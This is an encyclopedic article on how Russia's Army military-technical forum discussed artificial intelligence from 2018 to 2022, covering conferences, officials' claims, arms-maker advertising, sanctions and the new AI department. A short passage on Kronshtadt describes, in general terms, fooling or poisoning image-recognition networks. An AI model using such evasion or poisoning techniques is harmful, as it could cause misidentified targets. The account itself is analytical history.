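# Discussions of military artificial intelligence at Russia's Army forum, 2018–2022

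## The forum and its first AI conferences, 2018 and 2019

The International Military-Technical Forum "Army" is a large annual arms exhibition and conference that the Russian Defence Ministry launched in 2015 at Patriot Park, near Moscow. Officials, officers, researchers and arms makers meet there to show weapons, sign contracts and discuss what the armed forces will need next. Artificial intelligence (AI) was at first a small part of those discussions. By 2021 it was the forum's theme, and at the 2022 forum the ministry announced a department for developing AI.

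The Russian military uses the term "artificial intelligence" broadly. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the US research organisation CNA, said in a podcast transcript, Mind Matters News' *AI Development in Russia* (2020), that the Russian military defines AI as the ability to make decisions in uncertain conditions the way a human is supposed to. He said the military then mostly wanted AI for decision support, meaning software that gathers the available data and proposes options to a commander or operator, who makes the decision.

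### The forum and its discussion programme

Shortly before the 2018 forum, "Army-2018", the state arms conglomerate Rostec (2018) listed its parts as an exhibition, live demonstrations, and a scientific and business programme. The exhibition and demonstrations draw most of the visitors. According to CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter issue devoted to that year's forum, nearly 1.5 million people attended Army-2020, while a little over 11,000 experts took part in the scientific and business programme. Companies at the exhibition are promoting products, so their claims about AI should be read as advertising. In the programme's conferences, round tables and briefings, officers and researchers discuss what they want built and the obstacles to building it, though the defence ministry chooses the subjects and has its own reasons to sound confident.

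The forum's stated aims grew over its first years. In 2015 the ministry wanted to find advanced solutions for arms production and make military service more popular. It added arms exports to these aims in 2016, and training young specialists and "patriotic education" in 2017. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, told the organising committee for Army-2018 that the forum let producers and buyers of military hardware exchange experience and brought civil society closer to the army, the Russian state news agency TASS (2017) reported.

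The discussion programme grew too. The first forum had more than 80 events over four days, with 6,500 participants from the ministry, military schools, industry and science, as well as delegations from 59 countries. In September 2016 the ministry announced 26 round tables for one day of that year's forum, according to TASS (2016). For Army-2018, Shoigu said 151 events were planned, according to Army Recognition's *Digital technologies dominate discussions at Army-2018 Innovation Club* (2018); Rostec had earlier put the planned number at more than 140. Army-2020 had over 180 briefings and round tables by CNA's count. These totals don't show how much attention AI received, since the sessions ranged from Arctic equipment to military medicine. CNA found that AI and related subjects such as big data and modelling took up a larger share of the programme each year, but it gave no figures for that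 share.

The forum included sessions on AI from its first year. Army-2015 had a round table on AI and decision support and another on the state of military robotics. In 2016, one session dealt with the "intellectualisation" of electronic warfare (the jamming and deception of enemy signals) and another with navigation for manned and unmanned combat aircraft. The 2017 programme had a session on a "digital army" and one on AI under the Ministry of Economic Development. Only the titles of these early sessions are on record, and they reveal very little about what participants said.

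### The institutions behind the AI work

The Advanced Research Foundation (ARF) is a Russian state body founded in October 2012 to fund high-risk defence research. Analysts often compare it with DARPA, the Pentagon agency with the same mission. The ARF's task is to show that a concept can work, whether or not the armed forces adopt the result. It used an unmanned ground vehicle called Nerekhta to test AI and cooperation between ground robots and drones. In March 2018 the ARF proposed that the ministry organise military AI along four lines. *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (Bendett, 2018) lists these as image recognition, speech recognition, control of autonomous military systems, and information support for a weapon's life cycle. The last is mainly maintenance and logistics.

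The Era technopolis, the Defence Ministry's research campus at Anapa on the Black Sea coast, opened in late 2018. Young military scientists work there with engineers from state defence corporations and private firms. Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a CNA survey, that the ministry made Era its main centre for AI research and testing in 2019 and opened an AI laboratory there in 2020. Era answers to the ministry's main directorate for research and advanced technology, which organises round tables on military AI and selects the AI projects shown at the Army forum.

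### What the public record contains

The public record of the sessions consists of ministry announcements, the website of the Patriot exhibition centre, Russian news agency reports, company publicity, and summaries by US analysts who work from the same open Russian sources. It lacks transcripts and full agendas that would match speakers to subjects. Some of the discussion was not meant for the public. In CNAS's *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020), Bendett described the forum as one of the main platforms for both classified and unclassified talks on unmanned technology and AI.

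Much of the English-language account also comes from Bendett, who wrote several of the 2018 articles, co-wrote the 2021 CNA survey and is the speaker in both the podcast and the CNAS transcript. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. Edmonds and colleagues also caution that many of the people who speak and write about AI in Russia do not necessarily understand the field.

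### The March 2018 conference

The ministry's first large AI conference, "Artificial Intelligence: Problems and Solutions", took place at Patriot Park on 14 and 15 March 2018. CNA's 2020 newsletter mistakenly puts it on the agenda of Army-2018, probably because the two events shared a venue, but that forum did not open until 21 August. The newsletter's own source note cites a conference programme dated 14 March, and Edmonds and colleagues, writing a year later, also give the March dates. Bendett (2018), in *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI*, described the conference and its results in July, a month before the forum began. Those results included a request that officials consider the conference's proposals at Army-2018, which is enough to show that the conference came first. CNA also counts Army-2020 as the fifth forum, but it was the sixth, since the forum had been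 held every year from 2015.

This was a national meeting on science policy, with the military as one of several hosts, and it prepared items for the forum in August. Every account lists the Defence Ministry, the Ministry of Education and Science and the Russian Academy of Sciences as organisers. CNA adds the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, and Edmonds and colleagues add the Ministry of Industry and Trade. According to Bendett, the hosts brought together Russian and foreign developers and users to assess the state of AI worldwide and to work out how Russian academic, scientific and commercial groups could compete.

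Bendett had estimated a few months earlier that Russia's yearly domestic investment in AI was probably around 700 million roubles, or $12.5 million, while American and Chinese companies were spending billions. Bendett read the conference as an attempt to gain an advantage over these rivals through better organisation, because Russia could not outspend them.

The panels covered data mining, the analysis of unstructured data, intelligent robots, decision-support algorithms, big data, and systems of many cooperating software agents. Another panel covered fuzzy sets, a branch of mathematics in which something can belong to a category by degrees, so that a target can be "fairly close". The programme resembled that of an academic AI conference more than a list of military requirements. Representatives of the Academy, the Kurchatov Institute and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, a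 leading technical university, took part in the plenary sessions.

No published account names a speaker. The only remark on record is second-hand. Bendett told Mind Matters News that a Defence Ministry official at the conference had said, without elaborating, that AI would help Russia in cyberspace and help it win information wars. That same month, Shoigu called on civilian and military designers to join forces on AI to counter threats to Russia's "technological and economic security", and Deputy Defence Minister Nikolai Pankov said that hundreds of departments in the military universities were doing research related to AI, robotics and military cybernetics. Bendett reports both statements but does not say where the officials made them, so they cannot count as conference speeches.

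### The ten-point plan

After the conference, ministry officials released a list of ten recommendations. Bendett set them out in full, and the ones that bear most directly on the armed forces are these:

- The Defence Ministry, with Moscow State University and other scientific bodies, should create a laboratory for advanced AI software at Era.
- The ministry should hold a series of war games, over a wide range of scenarios, to find out how AI changes military operations at the tactical, operational and strategic levels.
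- The ministry, the Ministry of Education and Science and the Academy should study medium-term and long-term trends in AI and follow research in other countries, including its effects on society.
- The ARF and the Academy should prepare proposals for a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which would support theoretical research, infrastructure and promising projects. Bendett compared this with the US military's Joint AI Center, which had a similar purpose.
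- The ARF, with the Academy and others, should propose a system for checking whether "intellectual technologies" meet set requirements.

Another three points called for a consortium on big data and AI, a fund for analytical algorithms and programs that would supply expertise on automated systems, and a state system for training and retraining AI specialists. The ninth was a request that all "interested federal executive bodies" consider the proposals at Army-2018 and at National Security Week, a new event for the security agencies that ran alongside it. The tenth called for an annual AI conference.

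Several of the points are only requests for further proposals. Bendett noted that the plan was not yet an official roadmap and found no concrete measures in it to draw in private companies, although Shoigu had been asking for more cooperation between the state and industry. The war games are the only item about how armies fight. The others concern laboratories, training, standards and coordination, which suggests that in early 2018 the organisers saw Russia's problem as scientific capacity more than military doctrine. At least two of the recommendations had visible results. The Era laboratory opened in 2020, and the yearly conference moved into the Army forum in 2019.

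### Army-2018 in August

Army-2018 ran from 21 to 26 August. Shoigu said beforehand that digital technologies and the "artificial brain" and its uses would be main themes of the Innovation Club, an interactive area for new technology. "Artificial brain" is almost certainly a loose translation of the Russian for artificial intelligence. According to the headline in Army Recognition, these subjects dominated the club's discussions, but the article contains only Shoigu's advance description. There is no record of whether the federal bodies took up the ten recommendations that week, as called for in the ninth point.

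One session that did take place was a round table between Innopolis University, a technical university in Tatarstan, and a branch of the Defence Ministry's 27th Central Research Institute. A Tatarstan government notice, *Experts of the University of Innopolis discuss the development of IT* (2018), lists the subjects as information security, robotics, cloud data storage and distributed registries (shared databases such as blockchains). Heads of university laboratories, military authorities, ministry research departments and defence companies attended, but the notice names none of them. AI was not among the subjects, but the session is evidence that a civilian university and a military institute were discussing information technology at the forum, the kind of cooperation the March plan called for.

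At the exhibition, the arms maker Kalashnikov showed a system that, by the company's description, linked several weapons into a "single information space" and distributed orders using a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Once the system had confirmed a target, it was supposed to pass the coordinates to gun modules, an armed ground robot called Soratnik, assault boats and special forces. Bendett (2018), in *Russia Is Giving the World a Preview*, noted that Kalashnikov had tried to present combat modules with neural networks the year before and that nothing more had come out about them until that week. A demonstration at an exhibition stand is weak evidence that a weapon works, and even weaker evidence of what the ministry had decided to buy.

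### The June 2019 conference

The next AI conference was part of the forum proper. Army Recognition's *Russian Defense ministry prepares for Army-2019* gives that year's forum dates as 25 to 29 June, and the conference page that CNA cites carries the date 28 June. At Army-2023, Alexander Shelupanov, president of the Tomsk technical university TUSUR, said that participants had been discussing aspects of AI at the forum for a fifth year, according to the university's own *Искусственный интеллект и кибербезопасность* (2023). That would make 2019 the first year, which fits this chronology. Shelupanov may have been counting only the dedicated sessions, since his count leaves out the 2015 round table on AI and decision support.

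The title, "AI: Technologies for the Defense and Security of the State", was narrower than the one in 2018, and so was the purpose. CNA describes the goal as improving the way AI technologies get into automated products with military applications. Military and government officials attended, along with university representatives and research centres of the National Technology Initiative, a state programme for new technologies. Panels and plenary sessions looked at foreign AI technologies, and the round tables took up these subjects:

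- which modern AI technologies Russian and foreign automated systems already used;
- how far the introduction of AI into new or modernised systems had got, and what was holding it up;
- how AI was likely to develop in decision support.

"Automated systems" here may mean software rather than robots. Bendett told CNAS that the ministry wanted AI for automated information systems, meaning decision support for weapons and for the onboard computers of manned and unmanned vehicles. If the term has that meaning here, the 2019 agenda was mostly about software that helps people command and aim. The ministry devoted the second round table to obstacles, so it had presumably met some, but what they were is unknown. CNA names no speakers for the conference and reports no findings from the round tables. The ministry used nearly the same title for its AI conference at Army-2020.

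## The 2020 round table on AI for defence and security

The AI conference at Army-2020 took place on 27 August 2020, as one of 35 events in that day's scientific and business programme. It is better documented publicly than any of the earlier sessions, mostly because of one article, *Форум «Армия-2020»* (2020), published the next day in the Defence Ministry's newspaper, Krasnaya Zvezda. The article calls the event both a conference and a round table.

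Before the forum, the ministry announced a plenary session and a thematic section. The agenda was much the same as in 2019, according to *AI Technologies for State Defence & Security At ARMY-2020*, a notice in the journal *New Defence Order. Strategy*, which was an official media partner of the forum. The ministry called the 2020 conference the fourth, although the only earlier ones on record were held in March 2018 and June 2019.

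### Who took part

Six participants are known by name:

- Ruslan Tsalikov, First Deputy Defence Minister, who moderated the discussion
- Major General Andrei Goncharov, head of the research directorate, which organised it
- Maksim Vakshtein, deputy general director of the ARF and head of its information research
- Sergei Garbuk, director for research projects at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university
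- Anatoly Alexandrov, rector of Bauman Moscow State Technical University
- Vasily Burenok, president of the Russian Academy of Missile and Artillery Sciences

Krasnaya Zvezda quotes only Tsalikov and Goncharov. It lists Vakshtein, Garbuk and Alexandrov among the participants but does not mention Burenok, whose name comes from the CNA newsletter on the forum. CNA calls all six "known speakers", but it did not have a full agenda and also gives no remarks from the other four. The surviving remarks therefore give only the ministry's side. This is a real loss, because Garbuk and Alexandrov came from the universities whose work the ministry hoped to use, and Vakshtein came from the ARF.

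### Tsalikov's claims

Tsalikov began by saying that AI was meant to extend human abilities, not to replace people. He expected it to help collect, process and transmit data, speed up decisions, and support command systems.

The newspaper then reports that "elements" of AI were already in wide use for defence and security, and lists pattern recognition, the building of models, the search for solutions and the analysis of results. It attributes this to the conference in general, while CNA attributes it to Tsalikov. Pattern recognition here means computer vision, such as software that picks out a vehicle in an aerial photograph. The article does not explain the other items. In computing, a "search for solutions" usually means going through possible actions to find one that meets a goal, as a route planner does. The terms are broad enough to cover software that armed forces had used for decades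 before the recent advances in neural networks. The statement includes no system names, units or error rates, so it reveals little about what the Russian military could do in 2020.

Tsalikov also said that, judging by the technologies the ministry was using, "we are at the forefront" of technical development. This would be hard to believe as a comparison with the United States or China, given how much less Russia was spending. He may have meant that the military was ahead of the rest of the Russian state, since he then said that everyone, not only the armed forces, should use these achievements.

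Tsalikov's example was the National Defence Management Centre, which CNA describes as the armed forces' main centre for information analysis and management. He said it was serving as a prototype for management systems in any area of government, federal or regional. It is an odd example of AI, because a regional government could copy a single centre that collects reports and issues instructions without using any AI. The ministry had earlier announced that it would use AI at the centre to help with decisions, but Krasnaya Zvezda reports nothing from Tsalikov about what AI was doing there by August 2020.

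### Goncharov's proposals

While Tsalikov was offering military technology to civilian government, Goncharov said that AI had to pass from the civilian sphere to the military one, and that the results of Russia's national programmes for high-technology industries "can and must be useful" for defence. In its notice for the session, the ministry had promised proposals for a mechanism to speed up the transfer of AI from the "civil sector", and Goncharov described several parts of such a mechanism.

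One was a database of advanced technologies that several agencies could use. The Defence Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Higher Education had this in mind while working on access to the results of current AI research. In the Russian text, Goncharov is talking about access to research results, so the database would be closer to a catalogue of who has developed what than to a store of data for training AI systems. CNA's summary, "data access for AI research and development", could suggest the latter.

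He also said that officials were considering a publication, similar to a "White Book", on the scientific and technical problems of developing AI and other new technologies for defence. It would contain only unclassified information. Civilian laboratories without a security clearance normally cannot find out which problems the military is struggling to solve, and a public list would let them work on some.

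The last part was testing at the Era technopolis, open to projects that had passed a scientific and technical review and won a commission's approval. Goncharov did not specify the commission or the standard a project would have to meet.

The parts fit together reasonably well. The database would let officers find civilian work they could use, the open list would tell researchers what the officers needed, and Era would test the results. But Goncharov described all of this as under discussion or as a possibility. CNA's summary presents military testing of approved innovations at Era as a settled plan, but in the Russian it is only a possibility. Goncharov gave no dates or budget, and did not say how a project that did well at Era would lead to a purchase order. He also did not explain why a private company would want to take part, a gap Bendett had also found in the 2018 plan.

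The supply of civilian AI technology was also uncertain. On the day of the round table, the Ministry of Economic Development announced that the government had adopted a federal project on AI, according to CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia, Issue 11* (2020). Some of the project's research subjects, including computer vision and speech recognition, were close to what the ARF had proposed for the military in 2018, but its priority sectors were agriculture, healthcare, industry and transport.

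The state-controlled bank Sberbank had proposed funding of 120 billion roubles in the first draft, but the final version, approved in December, came to 36.3 billion for 2021 to 2024, according to CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia, Issue 17* (2020). This was still enough to plan support for at least 50 pilot projects and 569 small businesses, so Goncharov's database would have had something in it, though much less than the military could have expected a year earlier.

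Three Era researchers, Zayara, Nazarov and Zaitseva (2023), later published a proposal for testing AI in ground robots in the technopolis's journal. They wrote that existing acceptance trials concentrated on the robot's working characteristics, and suggested treating the AI as a complex ability and breaking it down into parts for testing. Era may well have tested AI projects before then, but three years after Goncharov spoke, its own staff evidently thought the methods for doing so were inadequate.

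### What the services wanted

The ministry's schedule listed more than 70 round tables and small conferences in 20 subject areas. CNA picked out about a dozen on information technology, and only a handful of these had AI in the title. As with the early forums, little is known about most of them beyond the title and the organiser, which show only who was interested in AI.

The Navy's main command held a session on assessing the risk of "emergencies of technological nature", with the aim of developing an AI system to support command decisions. In Russian official usage, the phrase covers accidents such as fires, explosions and equipment failures. The Navy seems to have wanted software that would estimate how likely an accident was, or how it might develop, and advise the commander. The wording implies that the system did not yet exist. Such a system would be useful to a navy that operates nuclear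 reactors at sea, but its purpose is very different from choosing targets. A separate Navy panel dealt with drones.

The Air Force's main command organised a panel on automated diagnostic equipment for the technical support of state aircraft, which include military aircraft. This is the closest topic to logistics on CNA's list. Diagnostic software can warn a ground crew that a part is wearing out, which affects how many spares a base must hold and how many aircraft can fly. The panel's title does not mention AI, and automated diagnostics can work with fixed rules, but the subject falls under what the ARF had called information support for a weapon's life cycle.

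More is known about the panel on military education, organised by the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, and their academy. New Defence Order. Strategy's *AI & IT Tech in Military Education At Army-2020* reported in advance that military universities would review Russian and foreign experience of AI in teaching and look for ways to combine information technology with traditional methods. CNA confirms that the panel took place, with 90 experts from 24 organisations. Neither source gives the panel's conclusions. The announced subject was teaching, so the Rocket Forces' role as organiser is not evidence of plans to use AI in controlling nuclear weapons.

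The military medical directorate and the Kirov Military Medical Academy held a session called "Information technologies and AI in medicine", but no further details are recorded. CNA's list omits another panel, on AI in communication systems with both civilian and military uses. *Use of AI Technology in Communication Complexes*, in New Defence Order. Strategy, quotes the ministry as saying only that the participants would discuss the prospects for this.

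In a statement published months earlier, in April 2020, Lieutenant General A. V. Gulyaev, head of the ministry's armament directorate, said that the "intellectualisation of weapons" would influence the State Armament Programme for 2024 to 2033, the plan for what the forces buy. He connected the phrase with better decisions based on large volumes of data and with a wider range of drones and robots.

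### The Roselectronics system

At the exhibition, companies were already advertising combat robots with AI. Roselectronics, part of Rostec, presented an automated system that uses neural networks to control groups of robots. According to CNA, the system combines information about targets from satellites, drones, radar and other sources and sends it to the robots. If it worked, a ground robot could act on a target that only a distant drone had detected.

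Rostec claimed that this made combat systems three times as effective by minimising the human role in command and control. No test supporting the figure is on record. Rostec did not say what it had measured, which could have been targets hit, time taken or robots lost. It gave no baseline either, and a threefold gain over operators who pass coordinates by voice would mean something quite different from one over an existing automated network. The company also said that mathematical models with "elements of artificial intelligence" made the system more reliable and stable, but gave no figures. The safest reading is that Roselectronics was promoting a product or a prototype.

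Rostec had made a similar promise before. In TASS's *Russian company to show off system able to control multiple robots simultaneously* (2016), a spokesman for the United Instrument-Making Corporation, another Rostec company, said that a system due to appear at Army-2016 could control ten combat units at once. It was supposed to transmit data and video over several kilometres without enemy electronic reconnaissance detecting it. The Kalashnikov system of 2018 also passed target coordinates between weapons. The idea recurred because it matched what the military wanted. CNA notes that Russian military authors had been writing for years about a "unified information space", in which all forces share the same data.

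Rostec (2026) later reported an actual trial, in which attack drones based on the Supercam aircraft shared target information automatically and engaged practice targets at a proving ground. Rostec called the testing preliminary. The announcement does not support the 2020 figure because it concerns a different system, and it too comes from the manufacturer.

Officials at Army-2020 described robots in similar terms. Giving his impressions of the forum, Shoigu said there were now robots that did the work of a soldier and had "neural control networks". He announced that the ministry would sign large contracts for drones and robotic systems by the end of the year. Lieutenant General Yuri Stavitsky, head of the engineering troops, made a narrower and more believable claim. He said Russian scientists were working on a neural network to control robots during mine clearance, apparently using scans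 of the terrain and unmanned systems that identify buried objects. There was a real need for this, as Russian forces had been dealing with mines in Syria.

### Google software and foreign processors

On 25 August, two days before the round table, the Russian newspaper Vzglyad reported in a headline that Russian military robots had turned out to be dependent on Google. Citing the article, CNA reports that some Russian defence companies used Google software to work with neural networks and built drones with foreign-made processors. CNA does not name the companies or the software, or say whether the Roselectronics system was affected. The software is likely to have been Google's TensorFlow, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks.

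Foreign products were easy to get and use, but the ministry had worried for years that they might contain backdoors and that sanctions could cut off the supply. Western sanctions in 2014 and 2015 had set off a long campaign to replace imports, and the ministry had issued directives favouring high-technology systems without foreign components. At the forum, RTI showed a videoconferencing and data-analysis system built on Elbrus, a Russian microchip. CNA also names two Russian organisations, Module and GosNIIAS, that were developing neural-network technology for the government. Domestic alternatives therefore existed, but it is unclear from these examples whether they could match foreign products or be supplied in sufficient quantity.

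This complicated Goncharov's plan, because civilian developers also depended on foreign technology. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* (2025) describes how large Russian companies used to build supercomputers from imported parts, including Nvidia or Intel processors. The internet company Yandex developed its own architecture for training AI, but Sberbank often relied on the American toolkits TensorFlow and PyTorch, and connected one of its supercomputers to Microsoft's cloud service for extra capacity. If the armed forces adopted such civilian AI, they would also depend on its foreign suppliers, unless someone rebuilt it on Russian hardware and software. The federal AI project set aside 6 billion roubles to develop specialised AI hardware and software, with a target of at least three systems by 2024.

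The dependence on foreign chips has lasted well into the war in Ukraine. Bondar (2026), writing for the US think tank CSIS, examined 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. The American share was about 69 per cent for memory, 57 per cent for processors and 38 per cent for sensors. Most of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics with both civilian and military uses.

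## AI as the forum's theme in 2021 and the congress of 2022

Army-2021 ran from 22 to 28 August 2021 under the motto "Artificial Intelligence: the Main Technology of the 21st Century". The motto covers civilian as well as military technology, which suited a forum where the Defence Ministry was asking universities and companies for help with AI. It is weak evidence of what happened there. New Defence Order. Strategy's *The VII ARMY Forum Focuses on AI* (2021) announced the motto and described about 570 items of military equipment and events at more than 40 sites, but named no session on AI.

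On 27 August Lieutenant General Vasily Trushin, deputy chief of the General Staff, told reporters that AI had been a key item in the scientific and business programme. He said the programme had also highlighted supercomputers, robots and "many other breakthrough technologies" (Interfax, *Army 2021 forum's business program focused on AI systems*, 2021). Major General Dmitry Gorbatenko, acting head of the research directorate, counted 211 events but did not say how many dealt with AI. Interfax reports no conclusions from any of the sessions.

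It is not clear which session on AI was the main one in 2021, or who spoke at it. The forum probably included an AI congress, because New Defence Order. Strategy's *Army-2022* (2022) called the one at the next forum the second. Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of the Security Council, which advises the Russian president on national security, gave a speech on AI on 24 August, possibly at that congress. TASS's *Artificial intelligence becoming tool of geopolitical influence* (2021) says only that he was addressing the forum.

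### Khramov on Western rules for AI

Khramov discussed who writes the rules for AI. He said that states, research bodies and companies were all trying to adopt technology that imitates human thinking, and that AI was therefore becoming a tool of geopolitical influence. In his account, developed countries, primarily the United States and its closest allies, were promoting "certain approaches to the basic rules" for AI from which they could benefit. He believed that countries that succeeded in writing such rules and making them international were seeking new ways to dominate the world. He concluded that this threatened Russia's national security and that Russia had to respond.

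Khramov's argument is partly plausible, because if an international standard describes what one country's companies already do, those companies can sell at once, while others have to redesign their products or pay for certification. But in TASS's account, he named no rule or standard that would harm Russia and did not say what the response should be. His argument also applies to any country that proposes rules, including Russia, and leaves out that a rule could make AI safer for everyone. He added that researchers were discussing scenarios for future conflict between human civilisation and a "community of machines", but TASS does not report that he connected this with the rules.

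### Kronshtadt and Era

Sergei Bogatikov, chief executive of the drone maker Kronshtadt, told TASS at the forum, apparently outside any session, that AI was already handling subsidiary tasks such as identifying targets, navigation, and marking out zones an aircraft should avoid (*Kronshtadt to protect new technologies using neural networks*, 2021). He did not say which of Kronshtadt's aircraft used AI this way, or how well it worked.

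He also said that machine learning had many drawbacks, and that people had already compromised or bypassed neural networks. He gave no examples, but the general problem is well known. A network that recognises vehicles may rely on details in its training images that a person would ignore. An enemy who identifies those details can change a vehicle's markings or shape so that the network misses it, or build a decoy that the network mistakes for a vehicle. Someone with access to the training images can also tamper with them before training. Either attack could make a drone overlook a target or strike the wrong object.

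Bogatikov said Kronshtadt was therefore acting "very cautiously" and trying to build systems that could resist such effects. He was still promoting the company's work, but exhibitors rarely volunteer that the technology can fail. His remark is also more useful than Rostec's claim the year before of a threefold gain in effectiveness, because he identified something a buyer could test.

The Era technopolis planned more than 20 discussions at its own stand from 23 to 27 August, according to Aviation Defence Universe's *Scientific Discussions to dominate Army 2021* (2021). The subjects included AI, robotics, medicine, computing and Russian-made electronic components. Participants were also supposed to discuss how to organise joint research at Era with military bodies and defence companies. Major General Goncharov had proposed something similar in 2020, which suggests that the procedure was still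 unsettled a year later. Tsalikov presented awards at the stand to companies and organisations that had worked with Era. Aviation Defence Universe (2021) reports that joint developments were on show there but does not describe them.

### The congress of 2022

By the next forum, which ran from 15 to 21 August 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine and Western governments had imposed much wider sanctions. Khramov had worried about Western rules, but the organisers of the 2022 AI congress, "Strategic Leadership and Artificial Intelligence Technologies", were more concerned about losing Western technology. In an announcement carried by Aviation Defence Universe (2022), they argued that under sanctions the "only possibility" for introducing AI widely was to move to domestic software, hardware and training data sets. This would take specialists from the whole country, so they chose the motto "National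 consolidation in the name of creation!"

The argument is strongest for hardware, because training a large neural network takes many advanced processors and a government can block their sale. It is weaker for software, because developers can keep using open toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch after sanctions begin, although they may lose support and cloud services. The announcement does not explain why the data had to be domestic. Two likely reasons are that a system trained on foreign images or text will be less suited to Russian conditions and that its users cannot be sure what is in the data.

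Bondar found American components in Russian unmanned systems, which shows that foreign hardware kept reaching Russia and that "only possibility" was too strong. But the ministry did have to change its plans. Bendett (2023) wrote in *Russian military debates AI development and use* that the ministry was looking for ways to adapt to the sanctions on high technology. The ministry's information systems department had prepared a round table for Army-2022 on replacing imported information technology in the armed forces. The stated aim was to examine the experience of switching to domestic platforms and identify the barriers, and more than 40 technology companies applied to take part.

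The published list of speakers for the congress's plenary session was provisional, with the words "as agreed" beside it. It had nine names:

- Dmitry Chernyshenko, deputy prime minister
- Ruslan Tsalikov, first deputy defence minister
- Alexander Sergeev, president of the Russian Academy of Sciences
- Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of the Security Council (the translation omits his surname, but the post and initials fit)
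- Maksut Shadayev, minister of digital development
- Tatyana Matveeva, head of the presidential office for information and communication technologies
- Vasily Shpak, deputy minister of industry and trade
- Valery Falkov, minister of science and higher education
- Mikhail Murashko, minister of health

Of the nine planned speakers, only Chernyshenko is confirmed to have spoken at the congress. Tsalikov spoke at the general plenary session of Army-2022, where he greeted the participants and said that the forum's growth showed Russia was moving in the right direction. That session is easy to confuse with the AI plenary. Denis Manturov, a deputy prime minister and minister of industry and trade, opened it by promising "a whole range" of advanced robots based on AI, according to Aviation Defence Universe's *ARMY 2022 International Military and Technical Forum begins with a plenary session* (2022).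 Before the forum, Tsalikov had also said that Russia had every opportunity to become a leader in AI. There is no published evidence that any of the other seven spoke at the congress. Only one of the nine planned speakers came from the Defence Ministry.

A conference on 16 August was just as civilian. Its subject was regional and industrial experience of AI "in modern geopolitical conditions", and the Institute of the Information Society's *The IIS leader acted as a co-moderator of the conference* (2022) describes the programme. The institute's chairman, Yuri Hohlov, moderated the conference with Tatyana Pakholko of the Moscow Association of Entrepreneurs. Alexander Kozlov, vice-governor of the Chelyabinsk region, presented uses of AI in the local economy, Aleksey Chernikov of the Perm regional government talked about the IT industry and game design, and Dmitry Ontoev described Moscow's experience.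 Vladimir Terekhov of Tyumen Industrial University presented the topic closest to security, "Garnizon", an information and analysis system for the emergencies ministry. Valery Inyushin, an adviser to a digital technology consortium, spoke about the risks of using AI to set goals and make decisions while "human capital" was degrading, presumably meaning a loss of skilled people.

The moderators concluded that the regions should revise their digital strategies, written a year earlier, to include AI. They stressed high-quality data, without which they considered machine learning impossible. At least one of the congress's three requirements, domestic data, was therefore also a problem for people who did not work on weapons. The conference may have been part of the congress, whose announced subjects included regional experience, but the institute describes it only as part of the forum.

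Military subjects had their own sessions. Major General Alexander Osadchuk, head of what was by then the main directorate for innovative development, listed a conference on the tasks of "robotisation" of the armed forces up to 2035 and a plenary session on using AI to help arms makers diversify into civilian products among the main events of 16 August. Aviation Defence Universe's *Day 4 at ARMY 2022 recaps the show participation* (2022) announced that the congress would hold a section on the safe development and application of AI on 18 August. It is unknown what "safe" meant there, but it could have covered protection against the attacks Bogatikov described as well as the control of weapons.

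### Chernyshenko's national AI centre

Chernyshenko told the AI plenary session on 17 August that a national centre for AI development, attached to the government, would open in September. According to TASS's *Center for AI development affiliated to Russian government to be launched* (2022), the centre would find and analyse effective AI solutions for business, science and the state, and draw on more than 2,000 participants in Russian AI. He also said that AI had so far brought the largest economic benefits in finance, healthcare and social services, and that 53 companies from leading sectors such as finance and telecommunications were already using it.

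In *ARMY-2022 Recap*, a CNA paper, Bendett and Edmonds (2022) trace the idea to the conference of March 2018. The purpose seems to have changed since then, from supporting research to acting more like a clearing house for existing solutions, mostly civilian ones. TASS lists "power structures" among the participants. The phrase can suggest the army and security services, but Bendett and Edmonds translate it as "authorities", so it may only mean government bodies.

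The organisers expected the plenary session to end with the signing of a memorandum on scientific and technical cooperation in AI. According to Aviation Defence Universe, Osadchuk said that day, before the planned signing, that the memorandum would unite efforts, provide ways to transfer AI technology and help develop Russian software and components. There is no later report that anyone signed it.

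### The AI department

The ministry had been planning its own AI department for more than a year. On 31 May 2021 Mikhail Osyko, a member of the government's Military-Industrial Commission, told a conference in Sevastopol that the ministry had decided to create one with its own budget. The work was to finish by 1 December 2021, TASS reported, so that the ministry would have a working "customer for artificial intelligence" the following year, meaning an office that decides what to order from developers and pays for it. Osyko said the ministry would be "a good engine", especially for practical application, which he said was missing.

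His remark helps explain why the earlier mechanisms had produced so little. Neither the ARF nor Era could order a system for the armed forces. A single customer with money could buy what a laboratory developed.

Osadchuk announced the department at Army-2022 on 17 August, more than eight months after Osyko's deadline. Buchaniec (2022), writing for the US defence news site C4ISRNET, reported him as saying that its purpose was to intensify the use of AI in creating weapons and other military equipment. The department was working at least shortly before the announcement, since a newspaper notice dated 15 August names it as the organiser of a review of AI projects. It is not known whether the ministry met the December deadline.

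Bendett and Edmonds report that the ministry spoke of a need to consolidate AI research scattered among its own departments, research institutes and arms companies. They expected existing military AI projects to report to the new department, and thought it might become central to policy. Buchaniec suggested that the department could be a counter to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had become fully operational two months earlier. That office is responsible for expanding AI across the whole US military, whereas Osadchuk's statement was about developing weapons. The Russian department's budget and staff numbers are not public, so the two bodies cannot be compared in size.

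Vasily Yelistratov, the head of the department, said in interviews at the forum that the "intellectualisation" of weapons extended across the services, particularly in high-precision weapons and in systems on land, at sea and in the air. He described the period as a transition from classical warfare to more "intellectual" technology. Although he expected a "war of machines", he said that training people in weapons, tactics and concepts was still essential. He did not name any system that the department had ordered.

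### How the review of projects worked

The department's review ran from 15 to 18 August, alongside the congress. The Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov took part in the examination of innovative projects using AI* (2022) reproduces the notice from the newspaper Industrial Weekly. Teams could present their work in panel discussions, as posters or remotely. The organisers expected teams from more than eight cities, including Sarov, a closed town with a nuclear weapons research centre. The range of formats was meant to let the experts judge projects at different stages, from early ideas to finished systems.

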